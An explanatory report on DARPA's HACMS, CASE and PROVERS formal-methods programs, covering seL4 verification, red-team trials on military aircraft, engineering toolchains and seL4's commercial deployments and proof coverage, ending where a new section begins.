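# After HACMS: DARPA's CASE program and the use of formally verified software in practice

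## What did HACMS show, and what did it leave undone?

Formal methods are techniques for stating mathematically what a piece of software must do and proving, with a computer checking the proof, that it does so. Researchers have worked on them since the 1960s, but for decades they were practical only for small programs. Between 2012 and 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether such proofs could keep hackers out of real vehicles. In its best-known trials, professional hackers took over a hobby quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter in their original form, but failed against the rebuilt versions. DARPA has since paid for further programs to bring the methods into ordinary engineering, and companies have put seL4, the operating system kernel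 at the centre of HACMS, into products. HACMS itself established a good deal, though less than some accounts suggest, so these later efforts had more to add than those accounts imply.

### Proving a program correct

A filter between a drone's radio and its flight computer may receive any string of bits, but it should pass only well-formed commands. A formal specification states this requirement as a formula: for every message *m*, if the filter passes *m*, then *m* fits the grammar for commands. An engineer could test the filter on thousands of messages, but a message of only 16 bytes can take 2^128 values, about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to test. A proof covers every path through the code and shows that any message, whatever its value, can reach the "pass" instruction only after meeting every condition in the grammar. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step of the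 proof.

The guarantee now depends on the formula. A filter that blocks every message satisfies the one above, but the drone would never obey anyone. Bryan Parno, then at Microsoft Research, described the same problem in Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). A specification that asks a sorting program only for a sorted list will accept [1, 2] as the answer to [7, 3, 5]. The filter must also let good messages through. *The HACMS program* (2017), by the program's three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, reports that the HACMS researchers proved both properties for their quadcopter. The vehicle drops any malformed or unauthenticated message, and its motor controller eventually acts on any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches it.

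### The seL4 kernel

Nobody could have proved all the software on a helicopter correct, so the HACMS researchers relied on a proof about the kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, which gives it control of all memory and devices. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and one flaw in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps apart from one another. seL4, a microkernel developed by an Australian research group, has about 10,000 lines.

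The kernel isolates programs with capabilities. A capability is a token that the kernel holds on a program's behalf. It combines a reference to an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, with a set of rights over that object. A program without a capability for an object cannot access it. Suppose component A's only capability lets it send messages on a channel from which component B receives. Then the most A can change outside itself is B's message buffer and B's state as a waiting receiver. This limit holds even if A is a complete copy of Linux, full of bugs and under an attacker's control.

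That limit holds only if the kernel itself has no bugs, which is what the proofs address. Klein and colleagues (2009) worked with three descriptions of seL4: an abstract specification, a more detailed executable one, and the C code. They proved that each later description refines the one before it, meaning that it can do only what the earlier one allows. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows, a property called functional correctness. This rules out buffer overflows, null pointers and infinite loops inside the kernel, whatever user programs do, because the proof allows them any behavior, including malicious acts.

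A proof of functional correctness doesn't show that the specification is any good, but later proofs partly address this. They cover integrity, which means that no program can modify data unless the system's access policy allows it, and confidentiality, which means that no program can learn another's information without permission. A further check shows that the compiled binary behaves as the proof assumes the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. These results hold for particular verified configurations (combinations of processor type and kernel features), and some have more of them than others.

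All of the seL4 proofs rest on assumptions, which the project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as modeled. About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

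Experience suggests that defects tend to occur in the parts of a system that the proof leaves out or takes as assumptions. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code, including boot code and hardware assumptions. An outside test of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, had a similar result. John Regehr's research group tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Those few were in a front end that the proof did not then cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware.

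Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Klein and colleagues spent about nine more person-years on tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel itself took 2.2. Besides proving the theorem, verification exposed 144 defects, many of them typing mistakes. Students' use of the kernel and early work on a port had exposed another 16 before the C verification began in earnest.

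Changing the kernel adds to the cost of verification. Re-verifying it after the team added interrupts and address spaces took one and a half to two person-years, though a small new system call took less than a week. According to Heiser, the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Given these costs, it makes sense to prove a small component that many systems can share, and to design each system so that most of its code does not need a proof.

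### The attacks on the quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA had separate teams build software for aircraft and ground vehicles, and hired a red team of hackers to attack the results. The aircraft team came from Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the University of Minnesota, the software contractor Galois and the seL4 group. It had $18 million and four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of the seL4 group, Trustworthy Systems. The red team came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, as Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) reported. It had the source code and all the design documents, but it was not allowed to tamper with the vehicles physically because DARPA cared most about remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once.

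The red team easily compromised the unmodified vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots, in less than an hour. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) blame configuration and memory faults in third-party components.

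The quadcopter's original software was one undivided program, so an attacker who broke in anywhere had access to all of it. The builders rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines, by the count in DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, and divided the mission software into partitions. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language from Galois that prevents whole classes of memory error, including overruns. This guarantee is weaker than seL4's, because an Ivory program can still compute the wrong result. The red team spent six weeks on the first rebuilt version and did not get in.

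Few owners of an existing aircraft can replace most of its software. For the helicopter, the team used what Fisher and colleagues call a cyber-retrofit, by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The mission computer, which handles the camera and the link to the ground station, had run a single large application on Linux. Engineers first put all of it, including Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, which alone adds no security. Next they split it into several virtual machines with restricted channels between them. Then they rewrote the most important parts, such as the code that authenticates commands, to run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in Linux with any bugs it had. The separate flight computer kept VxWorks,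 a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

In the summer of 2015, the red team had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter, and its remote attacks failed. The team was also given administrator rights inside the camera partition, to simulate a successful attack on the camera. It could run any code there and ruin the camera software, but it could not leave the partition or disrupt the flight.

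A flight test followed in February 2017 near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. One attack came from an infected USB device of the kind maintenance crews plug in. Another came from doctored camera software that tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team judged that the finished vehicles withstood most kinds of attack better than all but a few hardened systems already in service. The team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase.

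DARPA let the public try to hack the quadcopter in August 2021 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reported that nobody took over the drone, though participants could still break into its camera software. DARPA had disabled the drone for flight to comply with safety rules. The event was good publicity, but it added little to the evidence from six weeks of paid work by professionals who had the design documents.

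Even those six weeks can show only that one capable team did not find a way through. No number of failed attacks could prove the isolation theorem, because it covers every program that anyone could run in the camera partition, including attacks nobody has devised yet. But hacking can test for problems the proof doesn't cover, such as a wrong assumption about hardware, a badly configured channel, or a flaw in the unproved code that checks messages. Kathleen Fisher, the founding manager of HACMS, told Quanta Magazine that the red team's failure was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check".

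DARPA describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition, which is probably too strong a claim for the helicopter. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write that the tools gave no overall proof of system security and that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security analysis of the whole vehicle remained informal. The proof may also not have fully covered the helicopter's processor. Cofer and colleagues describe the original mission computer as an x86 machine and mention no replacement, while in 2018 the seL4 group listed its machine-checked proof as current only for ARM chips. If Boeing kept the x86 processor, the kernel's full proof did not apply to the helicopter's hardware, and the red team's failure there is evidence of good design and careful engineering more than of the proof's value.

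Some attacks lay outside both the tests and the proofs. An enemy can jam the radio, or steal an authorised operator's credentials and give the drone any order. The software will carry out that order because the team decided at the start that a legitimate user may do anything with a military drone, even crash it.

### Where things stood in 2017

HACMS left behind a small number of vehicles, all of them research prototypes, as the red team noted while praising them. In the last phase, the researchers also studied how the technology might be used in satellites, ground robots, shipboard controls and networked weapons. Each study ended in a report, and some included a trial on part of a system.

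Specialists had done much of the work by hand. Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter's re-engineering, with some help from the researchers, and this is the best evidence from HACMS that people without a background in formal methods can use the results. The kernel, the language and the analysis tools they used had all come from research groups, though. Software generated the code that joined the components, but people still had to decide where to divide the old system, which pieces to rewrite and which properties to require of them. Engineers who could do this without a research group's help were scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

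The program's managers also reported no military supplier that had changed its routine process. Lighter tools were already in daily use elsewhere. Facebook ran one called INFER on every change its programmers submitted, typically in under ten minutes, but it showed only that code was free of two kinds of error, null pointer exceptions and resource leaks. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues still listed integrating stronger proofs into normal development as an open problem. They hoped that military agencies would begin to demand proofs in their contracts, which would give suppliers a reason to build up the skill and then reuse it in civilian goods such as pacemakers. Years later, DARPA wrote that "until recently" the complexity of the methods had kept defence contractors from adopting them widely. Its next attempt at the problem, the *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* program (CASE), aimed to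 give systems engineers tools to design in resistance to cyberattack themselves.

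## How did CASE, and PROVERS after it, try to make verified design usable by ordinary engineers?

Systems engineers work from requirements, which by convention are positive, testable statements such as "the display shall show nearby aircraft within one second". Security requirements more often describe what a system shall not do, such as allow a radio message to give an attacker control of the flight planner. Testing cannot show that a system meets such a requirement, because the attacker may send a message that nobody tried. DARPA's *CASE*, the program's official page, gives this mismatch as the reason for the program. The usual practice was to attack a nearly finished product and patch the holes, which DARPA considered "generally ineffective".

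CASE aimed for cyber-resiliency, meaning that a system can continue its mission during a cyberattack, much as a safety-critical system continues to work after a random fault. DARPA wanted tools that would find security requirements before a system is built, verify designs against requirements that can't be tested, adapt old software automatically, and give engineers feedback they could understand.

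Several teams won contracts. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, led a team that included the seL4 developers, Kansas State University and the University of Kansas. General Electric's research arm built a tool called VERDICT. Galois and its spinout Tangram Flex received $5 million in 2019, according to Galois' *Creating an Assurance Model for Secure Embedded Systems*. The Collins team published a detailed account of a design, from the first threat analysis to the running code.

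### BriefCASE on a surveillance drone

The Collins tool set, BriefCASE, works on a system model written in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems. An AADL model lists the system's processors, programs, buses and the connections along which data can flow. It contains far less detail than the source code, but enough to work out which components an attacker's message could reach.

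In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues apply BriefCASE to a surveillance drone. Its original mission computer had four software components: a radio interface, a flight planner running on Linux, a program that divided flight plans into segments, and a link to the flight control computer. Tools that analyzed the model identified the ground station and the flight planner as the main sources of attack. This led to seven new requirements covering trust in the ground station, the form of messages, and the planner's behavior in flight. Engineers can reject a suggested requirement, giving a reason, and BriefCASE keeps a list of the rejections for certifiers who ask for one.

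To meet the requirements, the engineers used BriefCASE's library of transforms, which are automatic edits to the model. They added three filters that drop malformed messages from the radio and a fourth that checks the flight plans from the planner. One monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one, and another raises an alert if the planner stops responding. Another transform moved the planner, unmodified, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4, so that an attacker who took over the planner would be confined to that virtual machine.

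The engineers also added an attestation gate, which blocks messages from any ground station that has not shown its software to be intact. The drone sends the station a request containing a fresh number. Software on the station measures the programs running there and returns signed results, and if these are acceptable, the drone adds the station to its trusted list. To support this, the engineers moved the ground station's software into a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and put a measuring component outside Linux, where a compromised Linux cannot tamper with it.

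### One filter, from requirement to binary

One of the seven requirements was that the planner receive only well-formed commands from the ground station. This replaces a vague "shall not" with a property that can be proved. When an engineer accepts the requirement, BriefCASE records it as an open goal in the assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence.

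The engineer then chooses the filter transform and specifies which messages count as well-formed. BriefCASE inserts the filter into the model, routes the messages through it and attaches an assume-guarantee contract to it, which formally states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The filter's contract makes no assumptions about its inputs, since an attacker may send anything, and guarantees that the filter outputs only well-formed messages.

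A tool called AGREE checks that the contracts fit together. Collins illustrated the idea with a toy example in its account of the DARPA project. Suppose a system takes whole numbers below 10 and must keep its output below 50:

- Component A guarantees an output less than twice its input, so at most 17.
- Component B assumes an input below 20, which A's guarantee satisfies. It guarantees an output less than its input plus 15, so at most 31.
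- Component C adds the outputs of A and B, which gives at most 48.

The system therefore meets its guarantee, and AGREE can prove this without any component's code. If B instead assumed an input below 10, AGREE would produce a counterexample in which A sends it 17. Real components also have memory, so AGREE must cover sequences of steps of any length. It uses k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that whenever it holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next one.

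At this stage the filter exists only as a contract. Another tool, SPLAT, generates the filter's code in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof. SPLAT proves that the code means exactly what the contract means, and the compiler's proof extends this result to the binary. CakeML programs reclaim unused memory as they run, which can disturb their timing, so Cofer and colleagues advise caution for systems that need strictly predictable timing.

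The filter works only if messages cannot reach the planner by another route. HAMR, a code generator from Kansas State University, produces the software that joins the components and the seL4 configuration that defines which of them may communicate. An automatic solver then proves that the configuration contains every connection in the model and no others.

The last tool, Resolute, keeps the assurance case up to date. It treats the goal as met only if SPLAT has produced its proof, AGREE has verified the filter's contract, the filter is still in the right place, and the model has no route around the filter. If someone later deletes the filter or adds a bypass, Resolute no longer treats the goal as met.

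BriefCASE automates much of what the HACMS researchers did by hand, but engineers still have to get the specifications right. They must also work out how long each program can take to run, because BriefCASE gives programs fixed time slots but does not calculate the length of those slots.

Cofer and colleagues report that the finished drone software, running on a fully verified version of seL4, withstood a variety of cyberattacks. They give few details and do not describe an outside red team like the one in HACMS.

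### The CH-47F cockpit trial

The drone was the researchers' own example. For a harder trial, Collins used its Common Avionics Architecture System, a cockpit suite used in several American military helicopters, including the CH-47F. Engineers who develop that product did most of the work, and none had experience with formal methods. They had to let pilots and soldiers connect wireless tablets to the cockpit network, for instance to see nearby air traffic, without giving attackers a new way in.

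The engineers modeled the cockpit system in AADL, ran the threat analysis and used the transforms to design a gateway between the wireless network and the existing one. They put it on a video processing module already in the system. The gateway checks each tablet's software by attestation, filters its messages, and looks for signs of forged aircraft, such as a reported position that does not fit the reported velocity. The final demonstration took place in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021. The simulated attacks included malicious code on a tablet and broadcasts from aircraft that did not exist. According to Cofer and colleagues, the product engineers finished on time and within budget.

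This is better evidence about ordinary engineers than anything from HACMS, but the researchers helped the engineers with the most important part, writing the contracts for the filters and monitors. These contracts determine what the proofs mean. The engineers also had to write the network adapters and the proxies that let the gateway inspect encrypted messages by hand, because the tools could not yet generate them. Some of the code most exposed to attackers therefore lacked the proof that SPLAT provides for a filter.

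Other problems were more ordinary. The engineers at first underestimated the processing time of the complex monitors and had to optimize the code. Sparse documentation and unstable hardware slowed work on the tablets.

The kernel was another weak point. The helicopter module and the development board ran the same seL4 code as the drone, but on different processors, and at the time of the trial nobody had updated the proofs to cover the kernel on those processors. Cofer and colleagues expected the updated proofs to differ only slightly from the existing ones, and they may well be right.

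The trial also had no comparison group. Cofer and colleagues do not report the engineers' hours or estimate what the same gateway would have cost with conventional methods. Finishing within budget shows that the tools were workable in a funded demonstration, but not that they would save a manufacturer money.

### The VERDICT trial and outside assessment

Engineers at Raytheon, working with General Electric, tried VERDICT on an invented embedded system that combined old, modified and new parts. VERDICT compares an AADL model with a public catalogue of attack patterns and suggests defences from a US government list of security controls. *Experience in Designing for Cyber Resiliency in Embedded DoD Systems* (Barzeele, Suantak and colleagues, 2021) reports that building the first model, of the guidance and control module, took about three weeks. The analysis produced more than 30 requirements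 and 243 potential attacks on 13 components, covering about 60% of the known attack surface.

These figures measure how much the analysis produced and are weak evidence about security. A list of 243 attacks could come from a thorough tool or from one that raises many false alarms. Barzeele and colleagues do not report how many of the attacks would have worked, or whether the suggested defences would have stopped them.

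Their remarks on modeling are probably more useful. Raytheon had used another language, SysML, on many earlier programs, but SysML models lacked the connection details that the security analysis needs, so the engineers also needed an AADL model. A company that already has thousands of pages of SysML might reasonably object to building a second model for every product.

Sandia National Laboratories had a plan that someone outside the companies could have used to measure the security gained. Sutton (2018), in *Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE*, recommends looking for the "seams" of a formally verified system, where the developers may have proved the wrong properties or physical effects may break the assumptions of their model. Sutton also suggests that a red team use formal methods to search for counterexamples to properties the developers never tried to prove. A test of resilience would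 start with the attacker already inside the system and measure how badly, and for how long, the mission suffers.

Sutton wrote this plan in February 2018, early in the program, and it contains no results. No outside assessment of the finished CASE tools appears to be public. The evidence in their favor therefore comes from reports by the companies that built or tried them.

### PROVERS

CASE is now complete. In March 2023 DARPA (2023) announced a successor, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), for software developers and engineers without training in formal methods. PROVERS puts more emphasis on maintenance than CASE did, since a change to the software can break its proofs. DARPA wants tools for what it calls proof engineering. They would guide engineers towards designs that are easy to prove correct and reduce the work of repairing proofs afterwards.

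Collins leads one of the PROVERS teams, INSPECTA, which includes several of its CASE partners. BAE Systems has a separate $6 million contract, according to Joint Forces News' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024). *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) explains why defence contractors have lagged behind large technology companies. The technology companies have skilled staff, ample money and control over their own processes. Contractors struggle to recruit specialists, and the tools are often fragile and do not fit the way contractors work. INSPECTA tries to fit the tools into existing routines. For example, AGREE can run automatically whenever an engineer checks in a change to the model, and the engineer gets an email if the verification fails.

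The team has also moved to languages that more engineers are likely to use. It is replacing AADL with SysML v2, the new version of a language Raytheon already knew. Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, writes that SysML v2 is now about as expressive as AADL. Hardin considers the backing of major tool vendors necessary for mass adoption by the defence industry.

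For new components, the team chose Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. HAMR now translates the model's contracts into contracts for Verus, a Rust verification tool, and generates a skeleton program. The engineer fills in the skeleton, and Verus checks whether the code satisfies the contracts.

Part of this chain still depends on human judgment. *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* (Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 150 pages of formal theory that define how the modeled components should run. The researchers connect that theory to the code generator by manual inspection, so a mistake in the generator could go unnoticed.

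### A beginner verifies a firewall

The clearest evidence on usability comes from Robbie VanVossen, an engineer at the contractor DornerWorks who had no previous experience with formal methods. VanVossen wrote two firewalls in Rust for a demonstration drone, one for data entering the autopilot's virtual machine and one for data leaving it. *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4* (VanVossen, 2025) reports that the verification took 94 hours, six of them alongside an expert. Kansas State University supplied a first draft of the contracts and ideas for the approach, which VanVossen called "invaluable to getting started".

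Unit tests had already exercised about 95% of the firewall code. Verification exposed one new bug, a possible overflow caused by an unlimited packet size, and VanVossen changed the requirements, the specification and the code to fix it. The 94 hours of work also showed that the firewalls meet their contracts for every possible packet. The network driver beside them, also written in Rust, was not verified in the same way, and it contains ten blocks of code in which the language's usual memory checks do not fully apply.

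HAMR can also turn contracts into automatic tests that feed random inputs to a component. Setting these up took VanVossen another 12 hours, and the tests usually reached all the code. Hatcliff and colleagues say that DornerWorks found a tenfold reduction in development time. They give no baseline with the figure, and VanVossen's own account contains no such comparison, so the 94 hours are more informative.

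### The Launched Effects drone and the state of PROVERS in 2026

The team's main trial on a real product involves Launched Effects, a family of small, expendable drones that the US Army can fire from tubes. Collins makes the RapidEdge mission computer for these drones, and INSPECTA is building an experimental version of it. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the existing RapidEdge software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. It completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real processor type, and the simulated drones behaved as the drones had in an earlier flight demonstration.

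No drone flew with the new system. The team used a development board because it expected the flight hardware to change. The software needed more than one processor core, and seL4's multicore support was still under development, so two of the RapidEdge applications ran elsewhere in the simulation. In September 2025 the firewalls, the network guard and the behavior monitor were still future work. The team's progress was roughly equivalent to the first step of the HACMS helicopter retrofit.

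The team has since turned to AI for some of the work that beginners find hardest. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, May 2026) describes an assistant that turns English requirements into contracts. The test case was the controller of an infant incubator. Without special guidance, OpenAI's Codex worked for more than 33 minutes and could not finish a single block of contracts. The team then gave it reusable rules derived from worked examples, and had verification tools check each attempt and return the errors for repair. With this help, it produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. In the recorded demonstrations, the successful run also used a newer version of the model, which may explain some of the improvement.

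A checker makes this use of AI much safer, because it rejects code that breaks a contract and contracts that do not fit together. But it cannot check whether a contract captures the intended meaning of the English requirement, so an engineer still has to read the contract. The incubator work used a dialect of Scala, and in May 2026 Tahat and colleagues listed support for Rust and Verus on seL4 as the next step.

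By the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Hatcliff's group had extended HAMR with AI agents that draft models, contracts and code, and with monitors that check contracts while the system runs. The group was applying HAMR to several autonomous platforms, including RapidEdge. Galois had verified an existing C network driver for a deployed system. It used CN, a University of Cambridge tool that matured considerably during PROVERS. The driver is a sign of practical use, but specialists verified it, and they replaced the calls to seL4 with simplified stand-ins.

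*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by the Pentagon's head of advanced computing and software, still listed the shortage of such specialists among the obstacles to wider use. At the time, DARPA was paying for separate pilot projects, called Capstones, to gather evidence on costs and benefits. INSPECTA's last phase runs from September 2026 to September 2027, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. One of the seL4 group's tasks in that phase is to make its operating system and proofs easy to use for embedded-systems engineers with no background in formal methods.

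## Where is seL4 in use, and do its proofs cover what is deployed?

The largest known use of seL4 is in the electric cars of the Chinese company NIO. The kernel's developers say that air traffic controllers and several armed forces also use products that contain it. The proofs cover only some configurations of seL4, and none of these users appears to have published which configuration it runs.

### NIO's cars

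The carmaker NIO built an operating system, SkyOS-M, on seL4. Qu (2024), who leads NIO's platform software, reports in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* that SkyOS-M went into mass production in September 2024 in the ONVO L60, a family SUV. SkyOS-M controls body functions such as doors and lights. The team working on it grew from two or three engineers in 2021 to about 40 people in 2024. That year, NIO was still planning to extend SkyOS-M to other parts of the car and to certify its core services for safety.

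Qu also gives a figure of more than 600,000 vehicles, but this counts every car with any part of SkyOS, and NIO had been shipping other parts since 2022. SkyOS has four kernels for different jobs, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025), and its cockpit system derives from Android.

ONVO, NIO's family-car brand, has delivered more than 100,000 cars, according to the trade report *NIO's ONVO surpasses 100,000 vehicles in cumulative deliveries*. Autocango's *Refreshed ONVO L60 Features SkyOS Operating System and Shenji Chip* (2026) gives 12,029 deliveries for May 2026 alone. If every ONVO car runs SkyOS-M, seL4 is in more than 100,000 cars. The number may be much higher, because NIO planned to put the full SkyOS suite into more than ten models. These cars are clearly a fielded system, but the only evidence that they contain seL4 comes from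 NIO and the kernel's developers.

In 2021 Li Auto, Lotus and the self-driving company Ghost also intended to build driving systems on seL4. All three were members of the seL4 Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the kernel. When Heiser described the kernel's civilian deployments in March 2026, NIO was the only carmaker he named.

### Other products and fielded systems

MEP sells SureVoice Solid, a system that lets air traffic and maritime controllers talk to pilots and ships' captains. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, MEP chose seL4 to keep the system's functions separate and available around the clock. SureVoice is probably deployed too, but its customers and number of installations are not public.

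The evidence for military use is weaker. UNSW, the Sydney university where the seL4 group works, says that multiple defence forces have deployed AltaCrypt, a secure communication device from the Australian company Penten. UNSW does not name the forces or say how many devices they have. Heiser writes that seL4 is "deployed in national security systems" but cites no source for this, although he does cite sources for NIO and MEP in the same article.

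Outsiders cannot check either claim, but both are plausible because the Foundation says that many seL4 products cannot be made public. Even insiders have incomplete information. In *The seL4 Report*, Heiser (2022) compared the seL4 budgets then known and added that other defence and industry projects probably dwarfed them. One company doing this less visible work was Cog Systems, a founding member of the Foundation. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, Riverside Research, a non-profit that works for the US military and intelligence agencies, bought Cog in 2025 and continues Cog's work with seL4.

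Some companies sell operating systems and tools for others to build on. Kry10's operating system, KOS, is meant for connected devices that must keep running even during upgrades. DornerWorks sells VM Composer, a drag-and-drop tool for designing systems of virtual machines. The Foundation lists both as commercial products but names no customers for them.

The German company HENSOLDT Cyber once looked like seL4's main commercial backer. It made a chip based on Ariane, an open-source processor design, and paid for seL4 proofs on RISC-V, the open architecture that Ariane follows. In 2021 its operating system, TRENTOS, became the first product that the seL4 Foundation (2021) endorsed. The Foundation's current list of examples does not include TRENTOS, and there is no public evidence that any fielded system uses it.

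Neutrality, a Swiss start-up, first worked with UNSW to protect the communications of humanitarian groups (Trustworthy Systems, 2021). It is now developing Atoll, which will run customers' virtual machines on data-centre computers with hundreds of processor cores. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that Atoll "provides a mathematical proof of isolation between customer workloads", but the multicore proofs Atoll needs are unfinished. The Foundation's list of uses is more accurate, as it still describes Atoll as research and development.

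MIT Lincoln Laboratory's satellite operating system, Magnetite, is built on seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Program* (2025) includes a talk on moving NASA's core Flight System, a reusable package of spacecraft software, to Magnetite. Heiser also mentions Magnetite but does not report any satellite in orbit using it.

### Who pays for the kernel

The seL4 group worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, until CSIRO dropped it in 2021. The seL4 Foundation, then about a year old, appealed for new members and crowdfunding to keep tests and releases going. The group rebuilt itself at UNSW, and its verification leaders founded Proofcraft, a company that now does much of the proof work. DornerWorks and other firms sell engineering support.

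Car companies seemed likely to become the main funders. In Heiser's 2022 comparison, a planned industry consortium accounted for 82% of the budgets, the UNSW group for 14% and the Foundation for 4%. By 2026, the funders Heiser listed for seL4 verification were all government agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) paid for the security proofs on 64-bit Arm processors, according to Proofcraft (2026). Through PROVERS, DARPA funds further Arm proofs and work on LionsOS, UNSW's new operating system for seL4. Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cybersecurity research, funds the multicore proofs and the verification of LionsOS.

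The order in which the proofs were finished depended heavily on funding. With money from HENSOLDT Cyber and the Australian Research Council, researchers finished the main security proofs for RISC-V in 2021. The proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which are much more widely used, were not finished until August 2026.

### Why a deployed kernel may lie outside the proofs

seL4 has one body of source code, but engineers build many different kernels from it. Before compilation, a program called the preprocessor inserts or deletes pieces of code to suit the chosen processor and options. The proof starts from the result, so each combination of options gives a different program to prove. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, puts the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776. This is 2^40, the number of ways to set 40 yes-or-no options.

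Proofcraft has been rewriting the code so that one proof can cover many of these kernels. For example, the highest interrupt number on one chip is 187. The preprocessor used to insert that number into the code, which tied the proof to that chip. The new code keeps a name instead, and the proof works for any suitable value. Similarly, an ordinary "if" statement can replace a preprocessor instruction to delete code. The proof then considers both cases, and the compiler still produces the same binary. Within about a year, Proofcraft extended its proofs from three Arm boards to every Arm board that seL4 supported in September 2025.

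Features are a harder problem for proof coverage than boards are. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the proofs that Proofcraft finished in the summer of 2026.

| Kernel configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, without virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
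| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, without virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86, without virtual machines | Yes, except an optimized route for common calls | No | No |
| 64-bit x86, with virtual machines | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality version, RISC-V | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality version, 64-bit Arm | In progress | No | No |
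| Several processor cores | In progress | No | No |

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 lets engineers cap the processor time each program can use. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. If the loop had top priority, the machine could lose network packets while the loop ran. With the caps, a network driver can interrupt the loop but may use only 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the loop enough time to meet its deadline. Proofcraft calls this version indispensable for uses such as cars, but until June 2026 it had no complete proof of functional correctness on any processor.

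seL4 is difficult to verify on several cores because two cores can change the same data at once. Lewis (2024) therefore writes in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel "only when running on a single core". The planned solution, called a multikernel, runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

No verified configuration covers the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can write to. A system may also fail to meet the conditions of an existing proof. Until mid-2026, the confidentiality proof required engineers to permanently fix each group of programs' share of processor time when they built the kernel. Proofcraft says this made the protection hard to use. The kernel can now switch between schedules, such as one for booting and another for normal operation, and the proof still holds.

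Engineers use seL4 configurations that have no proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a crash on multicore Arm machines with virtual machines. This combination "is generally assumed to be working", it says, although nobody had verified or thoroughly tested it. Microkit, a standard framework for building systems on seL4, has supported multiple cores since late 2025, according to the Foundation's *Microkit roadmap*.

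There are clues to the configurations behind three of the products:

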